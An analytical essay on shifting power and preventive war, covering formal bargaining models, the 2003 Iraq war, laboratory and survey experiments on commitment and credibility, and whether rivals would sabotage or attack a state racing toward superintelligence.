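In the simplest bargaining models, power shifts on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, notes that the Japanese and German economies gained on America's in the 1980s, but Washington did not see a threat because neither government chose to build a powerful military. Iran was not catching up economically, yet a nuclear bomb would have protected it from an American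 invasion for the first time.

Weapons take years to develop. If D can see R investing in them, D can attack before they are ready, and R, knowing this, will not start. Debs and Monteiro conclude that this kind of commitment problem leads to war only if D is unsure whether R is arming.

The political scientist William Spaniel reduces their argument to a small game. Suppose R has a 0.1 chance of winning a war today and would have a 0.4 chance with new weapons. Building the weapons reduces R's payoff by 0.05, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If they do not fight, each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

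| | D waits | D attacks before the weapons are ready |
|---|---|---|
| R does not arm | R gets 0.10, D gets 0.90 | R gets 0, D gets 0.80 |
| R arms | R gets 0.35, D gets 0.60 | R gets −0.05, D gets 0.80 |

If D can see what R is doing, the result is peace. D would attack if R armed, because 0.80 is better than 0.60, so R does not arm. D then has no reason to attack, because 0.90 is better than 0.80.

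If D cannot see whether R is arming, R would arm if it were sure that D would wait, and D would attack if it were sure that R was arming. But if R were sure of an attack, it would not spend money on arming, and D would then have no reason to attack. So each side has to be unpredictable. R arms one time in three, which leaves D indifferent between attacking and waiting, and D attacks five times in six, which leaves R indifferent about arming. Two out of three attacks therefore hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" but not accidental, since D starts them deliberately, knowing that it may be wrong.

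A larger shift gives R more to gain by arming in secret and D more to lose by waiting. If the weapons would raise R's chance of winning to 0.7, D attacks eleven times in twelve. R then arms only one time in six, so five attacks out of six are mistaken. If the shift stays at its original size but D's losses from war are only 0.05, D attacks as often as in the original case, but R again arms only one time in six. If those losses were 0.4, D would rather live with an armed R than fight, and R could arm openly. Debs and Monteiro (2013) give the general rule in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, that war becomes more likely as the losses from fighting shrink relative to the shift it would prevent. The same conditions make the war more likely to be mistaken.

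D can keep the peace without perfect information. With these numbers, R would gain nothing by trying to arm if D had a better than 62.5 percent chance of catching it in time. Spaniel adds that even inspectors who might miss something can help, because they close off the cheapest places to build weapons, which makes it easier to offer R enough not to arm. Without inspections, R would want 0.35, which is what it could get by arming undisturbed, and D would rather fight than concede that much. If inspections raised the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.25, R would settle for 0.15, and D would keep 0.85, more than it could get from a war.

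Kocher thinks it "fairly big news" that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. That claim is too broad, since the argument for it doesn't cover shifts in power caused by economic growth. The argument also fits 1914 poorly. German generals could watch Russia's investments in its army and railways for years, yet the danger of a German attack did not stop Russia from making them. Russia's leaders may have doubted that Germany would attack, or thought that they would be in more danger without a larger army. The simple game leaves out this second motive, because in it the rising power arms only for gain.

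### Why nobody believed Iraq

Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iranian troops and its own people. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it promised to hand over its weapons of mass destruction but tried to hide some from United Nations inspectors, who caught it. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the regime then secretly destroyed the rest that summer. It kept no records of the destruction (Helfont 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). Iraq therefore had no proof when it later said, truthfully, that the weapons were gone.

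Admitting to past weapons programmes did not help Iraq either. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law defected with evidence of them, and Iraq admitted more of what it had done. American officials took each admission as further proof that Iraq lied. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further revelations made the UN unlikely to lift sanctions, but so did continued denial. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but his officials went on acting as if they had something to hide, partly because orders from the leadership reached them garbled.

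Inspectors also wanted Iraq to explain how it had deceived them. Saddam had assigned the deception to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups. American intelligence had penetrated the inspections, and the United States had already backed one attempt to overthrow him. He therefore kept inspectors away from the organization, and analysts in Washington assumed that he was protecting weapons. Americans also intercepted orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived, which Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the UN in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up, but Iraqi records show that officials were worried about traces of a programme that had ended long before.

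### The inspections of 2002–03

Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March they had made more than 700 visits to over 500 suspected sites. Butt (2019) summarises the results in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* American intelligence gave the inspectors the locations of about three dozen sites, none of which contained weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons program". Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, wrote in his memoirs that Iraqi officials had become "almost frantic" in submitting material and finding people to interview. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports to the UN were ambiguous right up to the war.

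The Bush administration described the danger in much stronger terms. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said she did not want the "smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Officials said that 60,000 aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, though experts at the Departments of Energy and State thought they were for rocket launchers. The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger was based on forged documents. In September 2002 American intelligence estimated that Iraq was unlikely to make enough material for a bomb on its own until the second half of the decade.

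Debs and Monteiro think that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they were no longer confident of detecting a future programme in time. If officials had put the chance of a hidden programme at one half, and thought that inspectors would find a real one 80 percent of the time, a search that found nothing would have cut the chance to one in six (0.1/0.6). In the first version of the game, D attacks only if it thinks the chance is above one in three, so it would have waited. In the version with the larger shift, the threshold is one in six, so the same search would only just have been enough to prevent an attack. The attacks of 2001 made the possible harm seem greater, which lowered the level of doubt that the United States would tolerate.

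David Kay, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, resigned in January 2004 and said that "we were all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported later that year that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended, though the regime had no written plan, and that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq still had them. If Duelfer was right about Saddam's hopes, American officials had some reason to worry about Iraq's future weapons, even though they were wrong about what it had in 2003.

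Historians have since questioned the part about Iran. Saddam told his American interrogator that he feared an Iranian invasion, and an Iraqi general spoke of "deterrence by doubt". But Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general later took the phrase back. Iraq had been saying for a decade that it had no banned weapons, and in a closed meeting in the late 1990s Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

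### Lake's critique

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, accepts that Iraq could not make a credible commitment, but thinks that rational bargaining explains too little of the war. Bush's officials already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, which made the commitment problem impossible to solve. Saddam could not send Washington a clear signal because he also had other audiences. Lake blames both governments for deluding themselves. He argues that the theory leaves out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a conquered country, and he calls for a new theory of war based on how leaders actually think.

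Debs and Monteiro concede that the Bush administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no weapons, but they argue that the war did not require misperception or multiple audiences. Many American politicians outside the administration supported it, and people still argue over whether Al Gore, Bush's opponent in the 2000 election, would have invaded too. Uncertainty and the expectation of few losses also help explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea or Iran, which could have done more harm to the United States and its allies. The Iraqi archives support Debs and Monteiro's argument because they undermine the idea that Saddam was bluffing Iran.

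Lake's argument about the cost of governing Iraq is stronger. In the game, D chooses to fight when it expects a war to cost 0.1. If the war actually costs 0.4, D has started a war it would have avoided even if it had known R was arming. The model can explain what a government does given such an estimate, but not why the estimate was so wrong.

Butt doubts that weapons were the reason for the war. *Known Unknowns* relies mainly on public statements made while the administration was making the case for war, along with Rice's memoirs. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence told Tony Blair that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". A government that was really worried about weapons should have become less eager for war as inspectors kept finding nothing. But the administration turned down several Iraqi offers made through intermediaries, including one to let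 thousands of American troops or FBI agents search wherever they liked. Butt thinks the United States wanted to win a war in front of the world to restore its authority after 2001, in which case no bargain could have replaced the war.

Debs and Monteiro could answer that finding no weapons in March 2003 was little evidence of whether Iraq would have them in 2006. Iraq cooperated with the inspectors only once 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Washington had reason to wonder what Iraq would do after they left. But Washington would have had the same doubt after another year of inspections, so on this view almost nothing Iraq did could have prevented the war. Butt admits that fear of Iraqi weapons is hard to rule out as a motive, and some of his evidence comes from unnamed officials interviewed fifteen years later.

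Historians remain divided in much the same way. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, distinguishes a "security school", which thinks the main aim was to protect the United States from weapons and terrorism, from a "hegemony school", which thinks the main aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. Harvey (2011) dismisses the usual story of ideology and deception as unsubstantiated. The rejected offers are hard to explain if disarmament was the only aim, so Iraq is a doubtful example of a war caused purely by uncertainty.

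### Disarming without a guarantee

Whatever Washington's motives, Iraqi disarmament was harder to verify than the naval limits of 1922, when each power could count the others' battleships. Iraq could have destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors in 1991, but that would have accounted only for the stocks they knew about. It would not have proved that Iraq had no others, because a laboratory is much easier to hide than a battleship. To prove that, Iraq would have had to spend years opening any building the inspectors named, including those of the security service that kept Saddam in power.

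Iraq also had to consider what the United States would do if Iraq proved it had disarmed. Saddam saw no reward for cooperating, and asked his advisers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors; which do you want?" If Iraq had proved it was harmless, the Americans would also have learned that they could invade at little risk. Disarming made sense for Saddam only if he could trust the far stronger United States to leave him in power afterwards, and it had given him little reason to. Butt writes that Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told an American commander planning the war that "we cannot accept surrender".

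## Experiments and statistics on shifting power and war

Historians still disagree about whether fear of Iraq's weapons caused the 2003 war, and no one can observe what would have happened if Iraq could never have built a bomb. Experimenters can compare such alternatives on a small scale by randomly assigning people to different versions of a conflict. Political scientists have tried this with students bargaining over money and with members of the public reading about imaginary crises. Others have searched the records of many wars for a link between expected shifts in power and attacks.

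### Fearon's model played for money

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had students play a game almost identical to Fearon's model. Two anonymous players, A and B, had a dollar to divide in each round. A offered B a share. If B accepted, the game went on to the next round. If B refused, each lost 20 cents and a computer drew lots, and the winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the draw was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second onwards, so A was the rising state and B the declining one. Both players knew all of this.

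Tingley varied only how long the game was likely to last. After each round, the chance of another was 30 percent in one version and 70 percent in the other, which gives averages of about 1.4 and 3.3 rounds. Thirty-six students played each version in groups of twelve. Each student played the other eleven once, then played them all again.

According to the model, B should fight in the first round of the long version whatever A offers. Fighting is worth about $2.13 to B on average, while accepting even the whole first dollar is worth only $1.56, because A will take 76 cents of every later dollar. In the short version, A should offer at least 73 cents, and B should accept any such offer.

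| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the model predicts | None | All |
| First time through | 55% | 54% |
| Second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Second time through, offers of 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers in the second pass, the difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about 8 percent of the time. The last row gives stronger evidence and is the fairer comparison, since B should refuse low offers in both versions.

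The model's numerical predictions were inaccurate. In the short version, it predicted no fighting, but half of the pairs fought, partly because A offered too little. Even in the second pass, A offered only 63 cents on average, and B was right to refuse that. In the long version, B accepted more than a third of the offers, although the model predicted it would accept none. Some of these players may have expected A to share fairly in later rounds. A player who took 80 cents and then got an even split in every later round would have ended up only about 17 cents worse off than by fighting.

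Players behaved almost the same across the versions the first time through, and came closer to the model's predictions as they gained experience. Tingley also ran the long version with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture refused 9 percent more often, but the margin of error runs from 5 percent less often to 25 percent more, so the result adds little evidence.

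The result goes against the familiar idea that people cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other, which Robert Axelrod used to explain why soldiers in opposing trenches in the First World War spared each other. When one side is about to become stronger, though, a long future gives the other side more to lose by waiting. This is very hard to check against real wars because nobody has a good measure of how much a leader cares about the next decade. Tingley mentions one independent experiment, by McBride and Skaperdas, which used a different model and also found more conflict when the future was longer.

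A's strength grew by the same amount in both versions, so the experiment does not show how much of the fighting the shift in power caused. The players also could not send each other messages, so they could not make promises. Tingley left it to later work to find out whether talk would have helped or whether A would have needed a costly way to bind itself.

Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) comes closer to testing the effect of the commitment problem itself. In laboratory games designed to separate it from private information, people fought much more often when they faced the commitment problem. When power was shifting, adding private information did not significantly change how often they fought. This supports Powell's complaint that his field had relied too much on private information to explain war. But the comparison covers only games with shifting power, so private information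 may still matter a good deal between states whose relative power is stable.

The small sums of money don't by themselves invalidate these tests, because the theory depends on how the prize, the odds and the costs compare, not on their absolute size. A bigger limitation is that no student had to kill anyone or justify a war to voters. The students also knew the exact odds, while German generals in 1914 and American ones in 1946 were guessing. Tingley thinks experienced officials might play closer to the model than students do. He adds that his students were mostly liberal, and that conservatives tend to be more willing to support preventive war. Both points suggest governments would fight more often than his students did, but the moral and political restraints on a real war would make them fight less often.

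### Do people trust a stronger state's promises less?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, put this question to a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Japanese-administered islands called the Diaoyu in China and the Senkaku in Japan. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. In the scenario, American experts take this threat to mean provocations against US forces in the area.

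The experiment randomly varied two details of the story. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region. The second was how China had treated an agreement it made with Vietnam five years earlier to divide another group of islands: it had either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then said how likely China was to act on its threat if the United States refused, how likely it was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in, and what the United States should do.

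| Change in the story | Trust in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No effect | −0.29 |

Greater power made the promise less believable, as the bargaining models imply, but only slightly. The true effect could be between 0.03 and 0.33 of a point, given the margin of error. China's power increased belief in its threat about twice as much as it reduced trust in its assurance, so overall respondents were more willing to give in to a strong China than to a weak one.

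China's record affected respondents' trust more than its strength did. They trusted a stronger China that had kept its word to Vietnam somewhat more than a weaker China that had not. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint more than weak ones do. They found no sign that a good record helps a strong state less than a weak one, though their sample is too small to rule that out.

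This is encouraging for a leading state that wants others to believe its promises, but the experiment covers only a modest range of power. Superiority in one region is very far from a decisive strategic advantage. A state that gained such an advantage would also have no record of how it behaves with that much power. Its rivals would have to judge it by promises it kept when it was weaker and had less to gain by breaking them.

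Cebul and colleagues argue that ordinary people think less about a rival's later moves than officials do, which should make an effect on trust harder to find in a public sample. They got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but even these respondents were answering a questionnaire, not deciding for a government whether to give up territory.

### What a broken promise costs

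When China broke its word in the Vietnam story, it also bullied a neighbour, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two by keeping the action the same whether or not respondents heard about a broken promise. In May 2024, he gave 1,515 American adults a story set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Half of the respondents also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise for China or to military restraint for Japan.

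Hearing about the broken commitment reduced belief in China's future promises by 0.40 on a four-point scale. The share of respondents who said they would likely believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91. The share fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Takei explains the gap by saying that people attribute a rival's bad behaviour to its character and an ally's to its circumstances. Americans may also have welcomed a stronger Japan. Either way, a leading state that broke a promise to a rival might lose little trust among its allies, whose cooperation it probably values most, so concern for its reputation would protect the rival less.

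Lower trust also did not necessarily mean less cooperation. For both China and Japan, Takei asked about support for the country's new policy, willingness to work with its government, trust in its government, and trust in its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and none of the three concerned willingness to work with the government. China did not fare worse than Japan on these measures.

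The prospect of punishment at home for breaking a promise could also tie a leader's hands. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested this with a story about an American president who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. Respondents disapproved more of a president who had broken such a promise, and Quek found the same with a similar design. But Takei and Phil Paolino, in work published in 2023, could not reproduce the result of Levy and colleagues. Takei calls the evidence on domestic punishment mixed.

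Even the positive results don't measure the penalty for breaking a promise as a share of the stake, which is what matters in the bargaining models. In the earlier example of a leader with a 0.95 chance of winning, the penalty for breaking a promise of one half had to be worth at least 0.43 of everything in dispute. A fall in approval or trust on a survey scale can't be converted into such a share, so the penalty may be real but far too small to stop a government that has a great deal to gain.

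### Expected power in the record of wars

Studies of real wars do not rely on students and questionnaires, but they make it hard to know what leaders expected. A researcher cannot infer those expectations from states' later power, because war changes it. Russia was much weaker in 1918 than observers in 1913 would have forecast, so a statistician who used the 1918 figure would wrongly conclude that Germany had nothing to fear from Russia before the war.

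Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a statistical model that forecasts states' power, then uses it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. It finds that as one state's expected chance of winning rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it.

This is the most direct statistical support for the preventive-war argument, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of cases. But a statistical model's forecast can differ from what leaders believed. Groves, for example, expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last far longer than it did. If such mistakes are random, they make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If leaders instead exaggerate the growth of states they already dislike, some of the apparent effect of fear of decline is due to hostility.

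The correlation also cannot show why the two sides failed to reach a deal. Bell and Johnson measure expected power and the start of wars, but not whether the rising state offered restraint or whether its rival believed the offer. The same pattern could appear if the declining state misjudged its chances or wanted a war anyway. Because wars are rare, a shift in power can raise the risk of war substantially and still leave peace much more likely than war.

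Todd Sechser's work on coercive demands bears more directly on trust. According to Cebul and colleagues, he found in 2016 that states are more likely to resist a demand when the state making it is nearby, has attacked them before or can send its forces far afield. All three make further demands more likely, so the threatened state has less reason to give in. Sechser acknowledged that his data could not prove that this explained the resistance.

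Some statistical evidence also covers promises that states kept. Takei cites Virginia Page Fortna's research on cease-fires, which found that peace lasts longer after a war when the agreement is stronger. She argued that breaking a strong agreement brings a government worse consequences abroad, and that this constrains its leaders, but she did not test that step directly. Governments that already intend to keep the peace may also be more willing to sign strong agreements, in which case the agreements would explain only part of the longer peace.

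## Would rivals attack a state about to lead in AI?

If one country builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, some people who work on AI expect a larger shift in power than Tingley's students faced. If rivals believed this country would win any later war, the bargaining models imply they would have reason to attack before it finished building superintelligence. The United States and China lead in AI, and most writing on this question treats the United States as the rising state, R, and China as the declining one, D. Both have nuclear weapons, so attacking could be far worse for the attacker than in most past wars.

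### From even odds to certain defeat

Suppose that in Fearon's model, with δ at 0.9 and a total stake of 10 as before, R and D are evenly matched today, but R is certain to win any war from the next period on. If D attacks now, it has a half chance of winning everything, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the cost of the war. If D waits, it gets at most today's stake, worth 1, and nothing after that. D therefore does better by attacking if war costs it less than 5 − 1 = 4.

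This assumes that the worst outcome for D is getting none of the stake. A government that expected a much stronger rival to overthrow it would consider being overthrown even worse. Suppose D values subjugation at −10, compared with 0 for getting none of the stake and 10 for getting all of it. Subjugation would start one period from now, so D discounts it to −9, and waiting is worth 1 − 9 = −8. Attacking is still worth 5 minus D's losses from the war, so D attacks if those losses are less than 13, even if they exceed the value of the whole stake.

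The threshold of 13 holds only if D would remain independent after a defeat today. If R would subjugate D after winning today as well, attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 to D before costs, and the threshold falls to 8.

Losses from nuclear retaliation could exceed any of these figures, because the model sets no upper limit on the losses from a war. The stake includes only what the two states dispute, such as territory or influence, but a nuclear war would also destroy cities that were not in dispute. If D put its losses in such a war at 50, it would never knowingly start one. But an attack on data centres might not lead to nuclear war. If D thought the chance was 10 percent, its expected loss would be 5, which would deter a government with a threshold of 4 but not one with a threshold of 13. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), a formal study of the same problem, states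 the general rule that D holds back only if its losses from war would be large enough.

An attack on data centres would aim to stop the shift in power rather than win the stake. If it stopped the shift permanently, D would keep its even odds and could expect about half the stake, which is again worth 5. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the thresholds of 4 and 13 would fall to 2 and 6.5.

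### Sabotage and the case for racing

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the argument against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems about to endanger their survival. They think these threats could keep the peace, because each government would hold back its own project to avoid an attack. Similarly, in the game about Iraq's weapons, R does not arm if D can see it arming and would attack.

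In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat to attack isn't credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects possible answers to such objections. Computing power for AI is still concentrated in few places and fairly easy to damage. A vague threshold can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. D could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show R how seriously D took the matter before either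 side used missiles.

Better defences could make this more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. This conflicts with a government's interest in protecting its AI systems from theft.

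Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to those who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped that military superiority in AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", a prospect unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

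They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that China has not grasped what superintelligence means, in which case there would be no Chinese rival to race against. The second is that the United States can hide its progress, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people involved. The third is that China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself, which requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The United States also gains little by racing if China can steal its research, and if China cannot steal it, China has more reason to attack.

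This is a good argument against anyone who is confident in both assumptions, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that a decisive advantage is merely possible and that China is also unsure about it.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute that racing is inevitable. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This conclusion depends on the low payoff they give a state that races alone, which reflects the dangers of war, of losing control of the AI and of a coup by whoever controls it. A government that put that payoff at 12 would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

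### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A rival that could still make victory ruinous for R would keep much of its bargaining power. Katzke and Futerman therefore accept that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear retaliation.

Those who think AI might undermine nuclear deterrence suggest that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that military planners have long considered a first strike on the enemy's nuclear forces, which could start and end a war within hours. He argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike feasible.

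Fearon, whose model gives the threshold of 4, doubts that rivals would attack. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025), he argues that nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect defence under real conditions beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command systems off any network, and find other ways to deliver its bombs. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such an opponent.

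Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (2026). Like the other side, they think a state whose AI did undermine deterrence could threaten and dominate its rivals as no other state could.

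Fearon's case seems stronger for the methods described so far. Even Delaney, who takes the idea of a decisive advantage seriously, thinks that swarms of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads working. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply in effect that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting what people can do. This is a reason not to rule out the danger, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

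If the sceptics are right, D has much less reason to attack. It would have less to fear from R's lead and would know that R's nuclear weapons could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The remaining risk comes from mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, though it did not expect nuclear retaliation.

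Some of the disagreement is about words. Delaney calls an advantage "decisive" if its holder would almost certainly win, even with heavy losses, and "overwhelming" only if the holder would also lose little. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it might decide that disempowering China was not worth the loss of trade, or of a few cities. A pledge of restraint would then be fairly credible, because the United States would lose a good deal by breaking it.

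### How fast, how visible and how long

A small lead could grow quickly if AI systems took over AI research, because better systems would help build still better ones. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance of this sort of acceleration, in which technology might advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents now do a large part of the work of building AI, and that this is arguably an early stage of the process. But writing code is only one part of research, and new ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they affect an army, so this evidence is weaker than it may sound.

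Delaney points out that a decisive advantage requires somewhat faster AI progress than an attack to prevent it does. China may not notice in time to attack if progress is too fast, but if it is too slow, China can keep up and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a transition over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Krainin showed that slow growth does not guarantee peace in the bargaining models. In AI, however, slow growth also gives a rival the option of copying the leader, which a declining state in those models does not have.

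The leader's progress would be partly visible. Satellites can see data centres, and Delaney doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out. But Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often misleading. Each side might overrate its own capabilities, adding a private information problem to the commitment problem. Delaney also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If those sceptics are wrong, China might watch the American project closely and still miss its importance.

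Uncertainty of this kind makes an attack less attractive. Suppose D thinks there is a 30 percent chance that R will become certain to win, and a 70 percent chance that the odds will stay even. If the odds stay even, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. On average, waiting is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 4.15, so D attacks only if war costs less than 0.85, down from a threshold of 4. If D values subjugation at −10, the threshold is 3.55 instead of 13. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes the same point without numbers. It treats uncertain rivals as the realistic case and suggests that modest signals of restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking.

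In her essay, Sarah Kreps worries about a long period in which governments can only guess at each other's capabilities. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because governments would soon know how they compared. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, since competitors already neglect safety and security to get ahead. Kreps is right that guesswork can lead to miscalculation. But D is less likely to attack while it doubts that R will succeed, so clear evidence of an American breakthrough could be more dangerous than continued doubt.

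The length of the lead also matters. If R were certain to win for only five periods before D caught up, waiting would be worth 1 now plus half of everything from the seventh period on, or about 3.7. The threshold for attacking would fall from 4 to about 1.3. Some analysts think espionage would make any lead this brief, and Delaney lists the hope of catching up as one reason China might not attack. He adds that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with stolen copies of the best American systems. A leader that was certain to win could also use those five periods to stop its rival from catching up, which would make the lead permanent.

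### Estimates of the risk

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. If it did that, he puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 percent. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

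By the same figures, the chance of effective Chinese sabotage is about 42 percent, and the chance that the United States would not yield to it is about 17 percent. Neither is the chance of war, because the sabotage might be limited to hacking or cutting cables. The figures are one analyst's judgment. He multiplies them as though the steps were largely independent, but he also says that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to hit back.

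In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude from three scenarios that states are unlikely to go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. Their conclusion can be consistent with Delaney's figures if most sabotage stays below the level of war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something as apparently harmless as a rival's software project, particularly while officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could give the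 United States and China another reason to fight.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The bargaining model suggests a reason. Suppose R already has its advantage and would certainly win a war today, but D will catch up next period and restore even odds. R is now the declining state. Attacking is worth 10 minus the cost of the war, while waiting is worth 1 today and half of everything later, or 5.5. R therefore attacks if war costs less than 4.5, which is close to D's threshold of 4 in the earlier case. But R might suffer few losses because it would be attacking a state it could defeat, whereas D would have been attacking an equal.

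The rising power might not need to attack its rival. It could demand that the rival stop its AI programme, in an ultimatum like the one George Fielding Eliot wanted the United States to send Moscow in 1949. A state with a decisive advantage would have fewer practical reasons to hold back than Truman, who had only a few atomic bombs.

### When a laggard can still threaten to race

A close rival can apply pressure short of war by threatening to race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain based on this threat. In the model, two states add to their knowledge of AI through research, and one is ahead. Any new discovery may be "transformative AI", which brings a lasting gain to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other. Research can also cause accidents that harm both.

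The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard gives up its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

In one worked example, each discovery has a one in ten chance of being transformative. Under the deal, the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race. Both accept it only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it could easily overtake the leader. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it would probably win even if the laggard returned to the race.

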